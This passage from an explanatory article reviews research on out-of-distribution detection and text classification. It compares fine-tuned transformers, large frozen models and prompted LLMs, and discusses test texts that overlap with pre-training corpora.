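When the OOD texts came from the same news site, fine-tuning helped, because the frozen network had mixed the known and held-out classes together. (The paper prints identical figures for two fine-tuning methods on this pair, which looks like a copying error, but a third method gives nearly the same result.)

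But a frozen network is less accurate at the classifier's own task. Training only a new output layer on top of it gave 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for fine-tuning the whole network. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping the fine-tuning early as a compromise. A developer could also keep two copies, a frozen one to detect OOD texts and a fine-tuned one to label the rest, though this would take more computing.

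### Does the kind of shift explain the poor results of 2022?

Van Landeghem and colleagues found in their 2022 benchmark that pre-trained transformers were much worse at novelty detection. This seems to contradict these results, but the two studies mostly tested different shifts. The benchmark removed a class from a dataset, which resembles the HuffPost pair, where the frozen network did badly. In the other eight pairs, the whole source changed.

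But that can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark's transformers must have been fine-tuned, since they had to classify texts, but Uppaal and colleagues' RoBERTa still scored 0.925 on the HuffPost pair after fine-tuning. The studies also differed in how they detected out-of-distribution texts. The benchmark used measures of uncertainty, while Uppaal and colleagues found that distances between vectors consistently beat two scores based on the classifier's output. They didn't test a small convolutional network, so we can't tell from their results why transformers did worse than one in 2022. To find out, you would have to test both the transformers and the convolutional network with both kinds of score, on a removed class and on a new source.

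Larger pre-trained models seem to be better at finding new classes. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, LLaMA models of every size detected far OOD almost perfectly without fine-tuning, but only the 65-billion-parameter version did satisfactorily on near OOD. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They fitted a single Mahalanobis distance to all the ID texts together, so they needed no labels:

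| Frozen model | CLINC150, out-of-scope requests | SST film-review sentences, texts from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.903 | 0.951 |

The largest Qwen3 model clearly beat BERT on out-of-scope requests but not on texts from other collections. It also beat the best fine-tuned BERT in the comparison on CLINC150 (0.821). The choice of detector mattered less with the largest Qwen3 than with BERT. A second detector, which uses a small extra network to estimate how typical a vector is, scored 0.163 below the Mahalanobis distance on SST with BERT, but only 0.002 below it with the largest Qwen3.

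### When the test texts are already in the pre-training corpus

A test set can be OOD relative to the labelled data and still be part of the pre-training corpus. Yelp and Amazon reviews were on public web pages, often with the star rating beside the text, before researchers made datasets from them. If a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews does well on Yelp reviews, it may have generalised, or it may have been pre-trained on those same reviews and ratings. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes such overlap as a way for a model to look robust when it isn't.

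Image researchers face the same uncertainty. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that recent models score near the maximum on older OOD benchmarks, perhaps because their training images already included the test distortions. They designed six new distortions to be OOD even for web-scale training sets. The new distortions were hard for current models, although the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

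Some developers publish their pre-training corpora, such as Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its OLMo language models. Anyone can search such a corpus for test texts. A search for exact copies would miss a text with one changed comma, so a common method is to look for word sequences from the test text that also occur in the corpus. A 12-word tweet contains eight sequences of five words. If six of them occur in the corpus, the overlap is 75%.

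Matching short sequences causes false alarms, because phrases like "I have to say that" occur everywhere, while matching long ones misses edited copies. The method doesn't work for very short texts, because a text like "Far too long" is almost certainly in any web corpus, whether or not a particular test set is.

A test review may appear in the pre-training corpus by itself, with its star rating, or as part of the whole labeled dataset. Only the last two reveal the label. Researchers can report accuracy separately for test texts that do and don't appear in the corpus, but higher accuracy on the texts that appear there does not prove that exposure helped, because widely copied texts may be easier to classify.

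None of this is possible if the corpus is secret. Wang and colleagues call a training distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative sample, and unobservable if there is no sample. The pre-training data of commercial language models are often only partially observable or unobservable.

A closed model that can complete a long test text word for word was probably trained on it, but failure to complete the text is only weak evidence that it wasn't. It is safer to use test texts written after the model's training cutoff. The publication date of the dataset isn't enough, because a dataset published in 2026 may consist of tweets from 2015 that the model could have been trained on.

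Pre-training exposure matters less for some OOD detectors. Uppaal and colleagues measured the distance to newsgroup posts, so a film review could count as OOD even if it was in RoBERTa's pre-training data. The likelihood ratio that Zhang and colleagues applied to text may benefit from exposure. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, attributes its success to what the pre-trained model has already learned about OOD data. Suppose the original model gives a film-review sentence a log probability of −40, and a copy fine-tuned on newsgroup posts gives it −60. The log ratio is −20, which marks the sentence as OOD because it fits the pre-training corpus better than the task data.

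### Large language models as classifiers

A developer can use an LLM to classify text without labelled data by giving it a list of labels, sometimes with definitions. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared this approach with trained classifiers on four tasks in each of eight languages. For sentiment in tweets, GPT-4 did better on average than a simple classifier trained on about 1,800 labelled tweets per language. The trained classifier did better on the other three tasks, especially those with many labels.

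One of those tasks was to assign sentences from the Bible to six topics, such as "grace", "recommendation" and "description". The Bible is very likely to be in a pre-training corpus, yet a small model fine-tuned on ten examples per topic beat GPT-4 by more than 5%. This is probably because the text of the Bible doesn't show how the annotators distinguished "grace" from "faith".

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, tested nine LLMs without examples on 14 test sets of parliamentary speeches, news and web texts. They compared them with models based on XLM-R that members of the team had earlier helped to fine-tune for each task. The table gives the average rank of five of the ten systems, where 1 is best:

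| Model | 3 test sets in English | 11 in South Slavic languages | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.33 | 2.55 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.36 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-R | 4.67 | 2.82 | 3.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.33 | 3.55 | 3.50 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.67 | 5.73 | 5.71 |

The fine-tuned model beat most of the LLMs on topics and genres but lost to most of them on sentiment. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues think this is because sentiment is a broad notion, while the topic and genre labels follow detailed guidelines.

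The LLMs may also have done best on sentiment because they had trained on those test sets. All the other test sets were withheld from the public to prevent this. However, all of Vajjala and Shimangaud's datasets are public, and the LLMs did best on sentiment there too, so exposure probably isn't the main explanation. Withholding a test set also protects its labels better than its texts, since some texts, such as parliamentary speeches, are published anyway.

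Fine-tuned models are still much faster. On the parliamentary topics, XLM-R took 0.02 seconds per speech and GPT-5 took 5.5. For 100,000 speeches processed one at a time, that is about half an hour compared with more than six days.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku, which received only a prompt. On ATIS, a set of requests for flight information, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Claude Haiku 84.1%. On the 150 intents of CLINC150, the difference could be due to chance (89.1% and 88.5%). After a switch to another app with different intents, RoBERTa scored 0% and Claude Haiku about 94%.

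The 0% follows from the design, because a classifier can't return a label it doesn't have. Still, the two kinds of classifier differ most here. Every request to the new app belongs to a novel class for RoBERTa, but a developer can make the prompted model cover the same requests by editing its list of labels.

### Large language models as OOD detectors

A prompt can also allow the answer "none". *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs* (2025) includes a typical prompt of this kind, which defines a text as OOD if it belongs to none of the listed categories. This definition covers only semantic shift, so the tweet about Mad Max would count as ID because "positive" fits it.

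*Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) tested an LLM with a similar prompt on 500 ID and 500 OOD items from each of four datasets. The LLM was right 72% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because it answered yes or no instead of giving a score, there is no AUROC to report or threshold to adjust. A developer can only change the prompt's wording, for example by telling the model to answer "none" when in doubt.

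In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) tested LLMs on dialogue from television shows and on conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot. The television dialogue had 30 known intents and the hospital conversations had eight. They also fine-tuned five copies of BERT on ten examples per intent and flagged an utterance when the copies disagreed too much.

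| Model | TV: accuracy on known intents | TV: F1 on out-of-scope | Hospital: accuracy on known intents | Hospital: F1 on out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ten examples per intent | 10.5% | 49.4 | 50.4% | 40.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, prompt only | 31.9% | 38.7 | 65.4% | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompt only | 36.7% | 11.6 | 87.2% | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, prompt only | 41.2% | 35.1 | 89.5% | 35.9 |

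On the TV dialogue, BERT got barely a tenth of the known intents right, so it probably flagged far too many utterances as out of scope. That may be why it looks like the best detector, since flagging everything gives an F1 of 50 when a third of the utterances are out of scope. The LLMs flagged too few utterances. Llama 3 matched nearly every utterance to some intent that seemed to fit.

Shortening the list of intents in the prompt sometimes helped LLMs detect out-of-scope utterances. Castillo-López and colleagues sent an LLM only the utterances on which BERT was uncertain. In one version, they also dropped the intents that BERT considered unlikely, which cut the hospital list by about half. Mixtral's F1 on out-of-scope hospital utterances rose from 13.3 to 40.5, and DeepSeek-R1's from 33.3 to 45.0. On the TV dialogue, the shorter list made little difference to DeepSeek-R1 and slightly hurt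 Llama 3. The hospital collection has only 29 conversations, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

Newer models may do better. Rodrigues and Vas report that Claude Haiku caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, and they count this among its advantages. That figure doesn't show how many in-scope requests it also rejected.

### Has OOD lost its meaning?

One argument for dropping the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is that few kinds of text are wholly new to a model pre-trained on much of the web, which contains tweets, reviews, laws, poems and many dialects. If the model is closed, nobody outside the company can check which kinds are new, so calling a text OOD isn't much use. Labelled data no longer provide a clear test either, since some classifiers have none. GPT-5 ranked first on average across speeches, news and web pages without any training examples for those tasks. On this view, researchers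 should report accuracy on each kind of text instead of asking whether it is OOD.

This argument is persuasive if "OOD" means "unlike anything in pre-training". It is weaker if OOD is defined relative to something a developer can inspect, such as a labelled dataset or a list of intents. There are also at least four kinds of cases where a larger web corpus may not help.

New label definitions are the clearest example of what can still be out-of-distribution for a pre-trained model. A forum's new rule about what counts as abuse may differ from every use of the word on the web. The Bible topics show that a model can have trouble with labels even when the texts are familiar. A precise definition in the prompt may solve the problem, but the developer has to notice that the prompt needs one.

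Text about events after the training data was collected is harder to classify as in- or out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues accept that larger models handle many OOD inputs better, but argue that adjusting a model's weights cannot supply facts missing from its training data. Missing facts matter a great deal for answering questions but often less for classification. A model can label an article about a new virus "health" without knowing anything about the virus. It will have more trouble deciding whether a claim about last week's election is true, unless the system looks up the result and adds it to the prompt.

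Private documents raise a similar problem. In one insurer's notes, "blue file" might mean suspected fraud, a meaning that would not appear on any public page. Here the developer has the missing information and can put it in the labelled data or the prompt.

For under-represented varieties, it's less clear whether the text counts as OOD. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the pre-training distribution as a mixture of sources:

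P_pre = Σ_j α_j P_j

where α_j is the share of source j. Suppose Swiss German makes up 0.001% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. By share it is almost absent, but that is still 100 million tokens, more than five times as many as Vamvas and colleagues used to adapt XLM-R to Swiss German. Whether such a text is OOD depends on the threshold τ, and for a closed model the share is usually unknown.

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that LLMs scored 2 to 7 points lower on South Slavic languages than on English for sentiment, and 3 to 10 points lower for parliamentary topics. Llama 3.3 lost only 5 points on sentiment and 7 on topics, although none of the eight languages its developers list as supported is South Slavic. The result may not carry over to dialects, because the study tested standard written languages, and smaller models lost 23 to 33 points on Bavarian commands.
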